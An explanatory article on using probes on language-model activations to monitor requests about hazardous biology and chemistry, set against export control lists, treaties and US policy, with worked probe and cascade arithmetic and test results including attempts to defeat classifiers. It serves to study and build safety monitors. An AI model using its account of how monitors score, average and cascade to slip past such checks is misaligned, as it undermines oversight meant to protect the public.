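# Monitoring AI models' internal representations of hazardous biology and chemistry against control lists

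## What would it mean to check a model's internals against a control list?

Checking a model's internals against a control list would mean giving the list's categories to a detector that looks for them in the model's internal activity while it handles a request. A control list is an official list of organisms, toxins, chemicals, equipment or know-how whose transfer requires a government's permission or is banned outright, because the items could serve in biological or chemical weapons. Almost everything on these lists is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and military purposes. Governments wrote the lists mainly for trade, where an exporter looks up a product and a customs officer can check the shipment against the same entry. Companies that run large language models now face a related problem with text, since a chatbot that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone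 planning an attack. Some of these companies have begun to use detectors that read a model's internal activity in addition to the words.

### One request and three places to check it

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot how botulinum toxin, among the most poisonous substances known, became a treatment for muscle spasms. The answer is in textbooks, but export control lists name botulinum toxin, so a developer needs a way to allow this question while blocking dangerous ones about the same substance. A detector (here, any automated system that flags content) can examine the model's input, its output, or the computation in between.

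*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used the two outer positions. One classifier read the user's prompt, and a second read the answer as the model produced it. The second classifier gave a new score after each token (a word or piece of a word) and could halt the answer midway if the score rose too high. For the student's question, the input classifier would have based its score on a toxin's name and the word "treatment", and the output classifier on several paragraphs of medical history.

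Reading the prompt and the answer separately turned out to be a weakness, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, and added a check at the third position, on the model's activations.

Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A language model is a stack of layers, and for each token, every layer turns one such list into the next. The model picks its next word from the last list. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list holds 2,304 numbers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the newer system, describes activations as intermediate results that the model normally uses once and discards. The model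 produces them both while it processes the prompt and for every word it writes, so an internal check can run at either stage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested theirs on prompts only, while Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs throughout the answer.

### What a probe measures

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small detector trained on a model's activations. To make one, researchers run conversations already labeled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. Running a probe takes little extra computation, as Kramár and colleagues point out, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

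To picture the pattern, suppose each list of activations had two numbers instead of thousands, so that every token was a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose also that points from harmful conversations tend to land toward the upper right, and points from harmless ones toward the lower left. An arrow from the harmless cluster to the harmful one is a direction in activation space, and the simplest kind of probe measures how far along that arrow a point lies. It computes w·x + b, where x is the point, w is the arrow and b shifts the zero mark, and then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With invented values of w = (2, 1) and b = −4, a token from the student's question at (1, 1) gets 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which becomes about 0.27. A token at (2, 2) gets 2, which becomes about 0.88. If the developer has set the alarm at 0.5, only the second token triggers it. A real probe does the same sum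 over thousands of numbers and combines the scores of many tokens.

A feature is also a direction in activation space, one that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. A probe's direction depends on labels supplied beforehand, but researchers usually find features without labels, using a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands), and then work out what each one responds to. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, with results from 2024) lists features found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for mentions of smallpox, one for engineering viruses to spread more easily, and one for mentions of chemicals, hazardous materials or toxic substances. The last of these would probably be active on the student's question, and there would be nothing wrong with that. Some of these descriptions read almost like headings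 in a control list, which is part of the appeal of checking a model's internals against one.

### Why use a government's list?

A probe can only learn the distinction in its labels, so someone has to decide what counts as hazardous. The developer made that decision for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built. They wrote a rulebook, called a constitution, that describes allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language. They then used a language model to generate example conversations for each category and trained the classifiers on them.

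A control list seems to be a better-founded source of categories, because anyone can read it and no single company chose what is on it. Control lists also have legal force, though they get it in different ways. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which governments align their export controls, and its lists take effect through each member's own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, and its three schedules of chemicals bind the states that joined it.

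Using a control list may also have a technical advantage. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on biological, chemical and general "high-stakes" conversations, and their design lost its lead over some rivals on the general set. They attribute this partly to that set's rules, which were broad and unchecked by experts, whereas experts had informed the biology and chemistry definitions. The general conversations were also about a tenth as long, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of good definitions, but it gives some reason to prefer categories that specialists have debated.

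It is less obvious how to check a model's internals against a control list when an entry describes physical facilities or equipment. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), for example, covers laboratories that meet a stated containment standard, double-door decontamination autoclaves and fermenters for growing micro-organisms. An exporter can use the list to check which fermenters need a licence, but it doesn't help a developer identify which sentences about fermenters are dangerous, and most people who write about fermenters are making medicines, food or beer.

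### Knowledge, use and intent

Arguments about AI and weapons often conflate three questions: whether a model has knowledge, meaning that it answers test questions correctly; whether it uses that knowledge in a particular answer, and so gives somebody practical help; and whether the person asking intends harm. The student's chatbot has learned a good deal about botulinum toxin besides its clinical history but puts little of it into the answer, and the student wants to pass an exam.

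Developers measure the first two, knowledge and use, in different ways. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) assesses knowledge with a test of virology troubleshooting. Within a year, Claude's score rose from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it. To study use, the company ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the results, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

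Carrying out a plan in a laboratory is much harder than writing one. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no benefit from the model, but the trial was too small to settle much. Anthropic still decided that it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, so it released the model with extra protections as a precaution. Google reached a similar judgement about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In a statement quoted by Kramár and colleagues, it said that the model gives some help at some stages of causing harm. These judgements are the main reason people are building detectors for this material.

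A signal inside the model does not by itself show which of the three matters it concerns. In *BioRefusalAudit*, a weekend hackathon project, DeLeeuw (2026) examined features that seemed to go with refusing a request. They were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, all of which the model answered. DeLeeuw suspects that the features respond to biology as a subject rather than to danger. The result is a caution more than a finding, because it covers a single family of small models and a statistical procedure picked the features, many of which turned out to track general technical vocabulary. Anyone who sees activity on a biology question still has to show that it reflects more than the topic.

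Intent is even harder to detect. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that enhance a virus in order to study it. Anthropic concluded that intent is difficult to determine, especially when capable users hide their motives, and that telling legitimate users apart will take "account and institutional signals". Activations depend on the text that the model receives, so if the student and a poisoner type the same words in the same setting, a probe gets the same activations for both. Some researchers describe their probes as detecting "harmful intent", as He and colleagues do in their title, but the labels in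 their training data record whether a conversation contains harmful content.

### Is anyone doing this already?

Probes have already been used outside the laboratory. For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran one on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a trial alongside the live service. The probe was trained on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a more compute-intensive classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade. Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and OpenAI added detectors on activations with its GPT-5.6 model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Google and OpenAI systems both monitor for help with cyberattacks.

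As of September 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly described a monitor that checks a model's internals against the individual entries of a control list. The idea has been partly tried, though, because one list has already appeared in training data.

Sharma and colleagues published a rulebook on chemical weapons and used it to build detectors that read text. The rulebook forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a "Schedule 1" chemical, and help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. It refers to the treaty organisation's web pages for the meaning of those terms. Anthropic uses the same category when it explains the method to the public, saying that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. The developer therefore took the substances from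 the treaty and added the activities that make talk about them dangerous.

He and colleagues applied the same rulebook to activations. They had a language model split it into self-contained rules and combine each rule with invented users, some expert and some amateur, and with situations such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For every combination, the model wrote one question that asked for forbidden information and one legitimate question on a related topic. They then trained probes on three families of open models to tell the two kinds apart. This is the closest public work to a monitor based on a control list, but it still falls short of one. It was research rather than a deployed safeguard, and the probe gives a single score for harmful chemistry, which doesn't identify the chemical that triggered it or even the schedule that chemical is on.

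Outside language models, some detection already starts from listed agents. In synthesis screening, DNA manufacturers check what sequence a customer has ordered and who the customer is. According to *Securemaxx*, a forum post about a screening tool of that name, a system called SecureDNA compares sequences with a curated database of toxin genes, regulated pathogens and "select agents", the American term for organisms and toxins under special legal control. Both the order and the reference are strings of letters, whereas a conversation about a pathogen has no reference string to compare it with.

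Checking a model's internals against a control list requires turning entries written for goods into something a detector can look for in activations. Whether this is possible depends on what the lists contain, how reliably probes work, and whether single features correspond to single hazards. The answer may differ for models that design proteins and genomes, whose inputs are closer to what synthesis screening already handles. Even a detector that recognised every entry would have to rarely disrupt the work of students, clinicians and vaccine researchers, keep working when someone rewords a request, and work with little information about who is asking. Export officials have dealt with several of these difficulties for decades, so their record is also useful evidence.

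## What do the biology and chemistry control lists cover?

Botulinum toxin, the subject of the pharmacy student's question, is on the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) and the US list of select agents. It isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, although that treaty's definition of a toxic chemical is broad enough to include it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans it as a weapon without listing any agents. These differences come from what each instrument is for. A treaty has to cover every weapon of a certain kind, including ones that nobody has made yet, so both treaties define weapons by purpose. Licensing officers have to decide which shipments to stop, so they use names and measurements. A detector built from a control list would also start with names and measurements, and would need another source of information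 about purpose.

### Two treaties and an informal group

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 185 member states. Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty sets no threshold quantity, and a flask of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, also summarises two articles that are in tension. Article III forbids states to help anyone acquire such weapons, while Article X commits them to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible for peaceful purposes.

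The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same kind of definition and adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The schedules serve only to identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. According to a note in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

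The annex sorts chemicals partly by danger and partly by how much legitimate commercial use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a weapons history or a high potential for weapons use, and with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities, as it may with Schedule 3 chemicals. The schedule number therefore roughly indicates how many people are likely to be writing about a chemical for legitimate reasons. This may be why the rulebook that Sharma and colleagues published starts from Schedule 1, where a developer can forbid the most content with the least inconvenience to legitimate users.

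The Australia Group began in 1985 with 15 members. It now has 43, including the European Union, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Australia Group (AG)*. Members meet once a year in Paris and agree on common lists. The group started with chemicals and added biology from 1990, as evidence grew that dual-use materials were ending up in biological weapons programmes. The 27 March 2026 version of its list of human and animal pathogens includes 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. The numbering has gaps where members have deleted entries, most recently a virus in March 2026.

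A second Australia Group list covers biological equipment, and a third, the *Export Control List* (2025), covers precursors. The third list has 91 chemicals. It gives a Chemical Weapons Convention schedule for 40 of them and marks another 25, including the toothpaste ingredient sodium fluoride, as not listed in the treaty. The group's members evidently think a chemical can be worth a licence check even when it is too common for treaty inspectors to count.

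### From international lists to national law

British law adopts the Australia Group's entries along with those of several other arrangements. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gathers them into one document and prints a code letter under an entry to show its origin, with A for the Australia Group and C for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The document summarises legislation, chiefly an order of 2008 and a regulation that Britain kept from its time in the EU, and has no legal force of its own. The convention's first schedule also appears in a separate statute, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The relevant part of that act, the UK government's *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors*, reproduces the convention's entries, including the formulas.

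The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern dual-use goods and technology and include the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. A separate programme regulates the possession, laboratory use and transfer of select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins. A university that keeps a listed bacterium and never ships it has no export to license, but it still has to register. The two systems therefore restrict different things even where they name the same organism, and a developer who wanted to monitor "the list" would first have to choose one.

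### What defines an entry

The table sorts the entries by what makes something count as listed.

| What defines the entry | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A named organism | *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium | Australia Group, pathogens and toxins |
| A toxin | Ricin | Australia Group, pathogens and toxins; also Schedule 1 |
| A single chemical | Sodium fluoride | Australia Group, precursors |
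| A family of chemicals sharing a structure | The family that includes sarin | OPCW, Schedule 1 |
| A genetic element | Any gene specific to a listed virus | Australia Group, pathogens and toxins |
| Equipment above a stated specification | Certain fermenters of 20 litres or more | Australia Group, biological equipment |
| Technology | Information necessary to produce a listed item | Australia Group, biological equipment |

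The Australia Group lists organisms by name, but it controls a pathogen only as an isolated live culture or in material that somebody has deliberately contaminated with it. A blood sample from a patient with plague contains the bacterium but would not seem to meet either condition. Some entries also cover only certain strains. The avian influenza entry applies to highly pathogenic strains, and the *Clostridium perfringens* entry applies to strains that make a particular toxin, so food-testing laboratories are free to exchange the other strains as reference cultures. A conversation with a chatbot contains no live culture, so most of an entry's conditions have nothing to apply to, and only the name can be matched.

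Whether a single chemical is controlled depends on its structure rather than its name. The precursor list gives each substance a CAS number, a registry number that chemists use to avoid confusion between names. According to a technical note, these numbers are not always unique identifiers, because some forms of a listed chemical, and mixtures containing it, have different numbers. Matching text against the printed names and numbers would go against the list's own notes.

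An entry for a family gives a chemical skeleton with some parts left variable, followed by a few examples. Sarin is one, and in the American version of its entry, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the examples follow the phrase "Not limited to the following examples". Where an entry names a set of interchangeable groups, every possible combination counts as listed unless the annex exempts it, even if nobody has ever made the substance. Nobody can write out all the names in advance, but a chemist can test whether a new structure fits a family. Schedule 1 has only 16 numbered entries, but according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, the OPCW's handbook contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals from all three schedules, most of which states had declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

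The control lists treat genes from viruses differently from genes from bacteria and fungi. Any gene specific to a listed virus is covered, so an automated check could in principle identify one by comparing sequences. A gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus must also be a significant hazard in itself or be able to "endow or enhance pathogenicity". The Australia Group defines that phrase to mean that inserting the gene is likely to make the recipient organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death. Judging this requires a prediction about biology, on which competent specialists could disagree.

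Equipment entries are the most exact, with thresholds that a seller can check on a data sheet. The list covers fermenters that hold at least 20 litres and can grow micro-organisms without releasing aerosols, and machines designed to make continuous DNA strands more than 500 letters long. The Australia Group also has a less strict category for raising awareness with industry, which includes smaller fermenters, especially when a customer orders several.

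Of the entries on the control lists, technology most resembles what a chatbot provides. The Australia Group defines it as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The information can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training and consulting, and it counts whether spoken or sent electronically. It must also be directly associated with a listed item; without that limit, the definition would cover many ordinary conversations with a scientific chatbot. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that technology controls generally apply only when the information is "required" for the item to reach its listed performance. The UK government limits "required" information to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance levels, characteristics or functions that put the item on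 the list.

This test works fairly well for machines. An engineer can work out which pages of a manual explain how a fermenter contains its aerosols and which explain how to connect it to power. It is harder to say what the listed performance level of a bacterium is, and the phrase seems to have been written with machines in mind. Small differences in wording between lists add to the doubt. The Australia Group's definition of "use" lists operation, installation, maintenance and repair, and joins the last items with "or", while the UK's military list uses "and". Lawyers could disagree over whether repair instructions alone are enough to meet the definition.

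### Lists of experiments

Some official lists name kinds of research instead of things. US policy has moved in this direction, and since July 2026 it has not centred on a list of organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or poses a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, undermining a vaccine against it, and recreating an extinct agent. The agent can be any microbe, infectious material or biologically derived toxin capable of causing harm.

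The document replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its drafters describe the change as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes the old frameworks as resting on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The break is only partial, because the policy drops the list of organisms but still covers similar kinds of experiments. The outcomes it names have a long history, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* had already noted that the activities in the 2025 executive order behind the policy closely resembled those in earlier rules. The policy also still relies on one list, of foreign countries, institutions and individuals "of concern", and research involving them cannot receive federal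 money.

The policy has no list of organisms, so researchers have to predict their results. Work that meets the policy's definition cannot receive federal funds, but work that might meet it can be funded after an independent review. "Might" means that people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely. The classification therefore depends heavily on which experts make the judgment. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health kept all projects it had already flagged on hold until its own rules were ready, and gave a deadline of 120 days for publishing guidance.

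The policy applies to funding and does not change the select agent or export rules. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when that research designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the result in a laboratory. It therefore does not cover a scientist who only discusses such a design with an AI model, though the White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments that combine biology and AI.

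The Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026), a fact sheet on security-sensitive biological agents, lists 11 kinds of "experiments of concern", which vary widely in how much legitimate work they cover. One is any use of the smallpox virus, which almost no laboratory has. Another is work that could enable the genetic sequencing of pathogens, which public health laboratories do routinely. Lists of experiments have an advantage for monitoring conversations, because people ask chatbots how to do things more often than they ask to buy a listed culture. But a detector that followed this list would hardly ever flag legitimate work under the smallpox entry, while the sequencing entry would lead it to flag such work every day.

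### Purpose, quantity and publication

For most of what people ship or publish, the need for a licence depends on the rules surrounding the control lists as well as on the lists themselves. These rules can exempt a listed item or require a licence for an unlisted one.

Quantity thresholds usually decide who must report. According to the UK government's guide to the forms, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a site must declare its plans if it expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. Below that amount, the site doesn't have to make this declaration, but a smaller batch made for a weapon would still be a chemical weapon, because the treaty's definition has no minimum. Such thresholds are useful to an inspector with limited time, but they give little help in judging a written question, where the amounts may be missing or invented.

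Medical exemptions remove whole classes of product from control. The Australia Group's pathogen list does not cover an agent in the form of a vaccine if a regulator has licensed the vaccine or authorised a clinical trial of it. Botulinum toxin has a separate exemption for pharmaceutical formulations that are intended for treating patients, packaged for clinical use and approved by a state authority. Purified toxin in a laboratory flask therefore needs an export licence, but the approved product in a clinic's refrigerator does not. An honest answer to a student who asks how the toxin is made into the medicine has to discuss both, and would use the word "botulinum" for each.

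Catch-all controls cover items that are on no list. Under the UK government's *Military end-use controls*, an exporter of an unlisted item may need a licence if officials have given written notice that it may have a military use in an embargoed country, or if the exporter is aware of such a use. SIPRI describes a similar rule for unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the United States, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular transaction by notifying the company in writing or orally, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Australia's equivalent is a 1995 act that covers services as well as goods.

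Catch-all rules weaken the case for treating a list as the boundary of what is dangerous. Governments adopted them because a determined buyer can do harm with unlisted items. A detector that recognised every listed item would still cover less than the law does, because it would miss unlisted items whose control depends on the recipient's plans.

The exclusions for information matter most for chatbots. Article 18 of the UK government's *Export Control Order 2008* exempts technology that is in the public domain, is transferred in the course of basic scientific research, or is the minimum needed for a patent application. The Australia Group has the same three exemptions. It counts information as public if it has been made available with no restrictions other than copyright on passing it on. Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific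 practical aim.

According to University of Cambridge guidance, information does not count as public if readers have to register for it or buy it from a supplier who controls access. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal for export lawyers, reported British officials' clarification that an author needs a licence to send controlled research abroad for peer review, because it has not yet been published. The requirement lapses on publication. A probe could not tell whether a manuscript still needed a licence, because the text may be the same before and after publication.

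The exclusions do not always apply. According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, the exemption for basic research does not apply where officials have concerns about the end use, the end user or the destination. Cambridge gives its staff similar advice about weapons of mass destruction. Purpose can therefore remove the exemption for basic research, as well as bring an unlisted item under control.

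### Is an AI model's answer an export?

A chatbot's answer about a listed item could be a controlled export only if it meets the legal definition of technology, somebody transfers it to a foreign recipient, and no exclusion covers it. Lawyers have argued about all three conditions, mostly under American law, and there has been little official guidance.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a December 2025 commentary that draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, argues that the legal definitions depend on what information does, not on whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. Definitions elsewhere seem compatible with this. In Canada, disclosing the content of controlled technology in any manner to a place outside the country is a transfer, according to Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs*. British barristers argue in 3PB's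 *AI and Intellectual Property* that a model is itself controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for a controlled item.

Tests by the Law Reform Institute suggest that the question is practical. Working with a specialist in classifying military items, its researchers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of defence article. These categories come from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items and are stricter than the American rules for dual-use goods. The institute did not disclose which categories were involved, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were right. The tests show that models can write controlled kinds of text, but they don't establish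 how often models do so or whether they would do so for biology and chemistry.

It is less clear who the exporter would be. American rules describe the exporter as the person with authority to determine and control the sending of an item. When an engineer emails a drawing to a factory overseas, that is the engineer or the employer. But someone in another country who types a question into an American chatbot is the recipient. The Just Security commentary, which is a reasoned opinion and not a ruling, concludes that the most defensible candidate is the company that built the model and gave the user access. If so, the company's legal exposure is considerable, because civil liability for export violations is strict. The company would not automatically escape responsibility if a user tricked the model into answering.

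Much of what a chatbot writes repeats publicly available material, which the exclusion for published information should cover. The student's answer surely falls in this category. The commentary argues that the exclusion may not cover everything, because a model can extend scattered facts or combine them into guidance that nobody has published, and a response written for one user is not itself a publication. This argument is strongest when combining the facts required expertise and weaker for a summary that any librarian could have assembled, but the commentary offers no test for telling the two apart.

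If individual answers are exports, a company would have to classify them as it produces them. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one document falls under the rules. Whether an export is allowed also depends on the recipient's location and nationality, which users can misstate. The same passage might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The commentary judges that current automated systems cannot reliably make such decisions, and that blocking every subject on the lists would severely limit the models for legitimate users. It recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields and not expect perfect compliance.

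In June 2026 the US government instead restricted access to whole models. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The reported concern was cyberattacks. The department used the same power CSET describes, which lets it "inform" a company that it needs a licence. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

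The letter treated remote use of a model as a release of controlled technology. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode is evidence that officials are willing to claim authority over remote access, but it does little to show whether a court would uphold that claim.

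In November, BIS addressed remote access again, this time with a rule on advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for such hardware in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule regulates who can rent the machines but does not settle whether a paragraph about a listed toxin is an export.

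The value of monitoring activations depends heavily on which theory is adopted. If the export takes place when a foreign user gains access, the law applies before the model processes any text, and the company needs to check users' identities. If each answer is a separate export, the company needs a way to sort answers, and a detector would be an obvious thing to try. SIPRI's study of AI models and training data found that many states are unsure how the existing rules apply, so other countries may not settle the question first.

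Even a clearer American statute might face a constitutional objection. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech may extend to some extent to what a model writes. It is also an open question how much the amendment would protect an answer that counts as controlled technology.

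## How do probes on activations work, and how well?

If every answer about a listed item could be a separate export, a company would need a check that uses little enough computation to run on everything its chatbot writes. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, meets this requirement because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed. Choosing good training examples is harder, as is turning thousands of scores, one for each token, into a single decision.

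### Training a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations, z, and a function called a sigmoid turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w·x + b, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Researchers label pairs of user prompts and model answers as harmful or harmless, then train the probe on these pairs to find the weights w and the constant b.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, the weights were (0.5, −1, 1) and b was −1. In the pharmacy student's exchange about botulinum toxin, the word "toxin" might have activations of (2, 1, 2). The weighted sum plus b is 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this harmless exchange.

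Training reduces such errors. The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. Here the penalty is 1.31, whereas a score of 0.05 would have given a penalty of only 0.05. The training program shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the penalty, in proportion to the size of the error and the activation. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.35, −1.07, 0.85) and b becomes −1.07, so the same token now scores 0.57. That is still too high, but after many corrections on both kinds of exchange, the weights settle on the combination that best separates the two labels.

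### Combining the scores of many tokens

A high score on one token is a poor reason to stop an answer. Suppose that "toxin" had a z of 1 and the tokens around it had values of −3, −2 and −2. The four values average −1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.18, so the alarm stays off. A passage of instructions might instead have values of 1, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1 and trigger the alarm. For the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one stray peak could not flag a whole exchange. In use, they replaced this with a running average that blends each new score into the previous result, so the program stores one number instead of the last 16.

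Labels are also a problem because each one covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer as the model writes it. For example, two exchanges might open with the same history of botulinum toxin before one asks about production. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless in both.

The team solved this by giving more weight to positions where the averaged score is already high. If three positions have averages of −3, −3 and 2, the third receives almost 99% of the weight. A harmful label therefore applies mainly to the passage that looks harmful. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the most suspicious passage, which suits a system in which a single alarm halts the answer. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and it performed best with both.

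The probe also uses activations from every layer of the model, and it performed worse when the team gave it fewer layers. Other researchers use a single layer, which is simpler, but they first have to find a good one.

### Why probes are cheap, and what a cascade adds

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

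In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how much accuracy is lost by making this saving. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts that a language model had written from a rulebook. Half of the prompts were requests for information about making biological weapons. The test set included about 4,000 dangerous questions in altered forms and 2,500 prompts that people had written while trying to defeat a different set of classifiers.

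The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model. One kept a running average of token scores and took its highest value. Another read the activations at the end of the prompt, after an added question asking whether the text contained harmful biological information. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. Retraining the model's final layer as a classifier took more computation than a probe but worked better than any of them, matching a separate classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the main model.

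A developer can get much of a larger classifier's accuracy with little compute by using a cascade, in which a probe checks every prompt and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. The average compute needed to check a harmless prompt is the probe's compute plus f times the classifier's, where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the classifier uses as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the average is 5.1% of the main model's compute, compared with 100% if the classifier checked every prompt. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to cut the compute of their most compute-intensive classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. They did not test the cascade against people trying to defeat it, and their compute figures were illustrative because the true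 ones were confidential.

The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so it cannot catch anything the first misses. A developer therefore sets the first threshold low and accepts many false alarms, which use computing time but do not interrupt the user.

### The cascade on Claude

The newer system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows this design, with a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage. For exchanges that reach this stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's z. If the student's exchange had a z of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the final score would be −0.25. That is below an alarm threshold of zero, so the answer would continue.

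Blending works because the two detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier on these attempts, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team chose the blend for each pair of detectors on the same data they used to test it, which usually inflates the result. An equal blend did nearly as well, so the inflation is probably small.

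The table gives the paper's comparison of four systems. Cost is relative to the older design, which has separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
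| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

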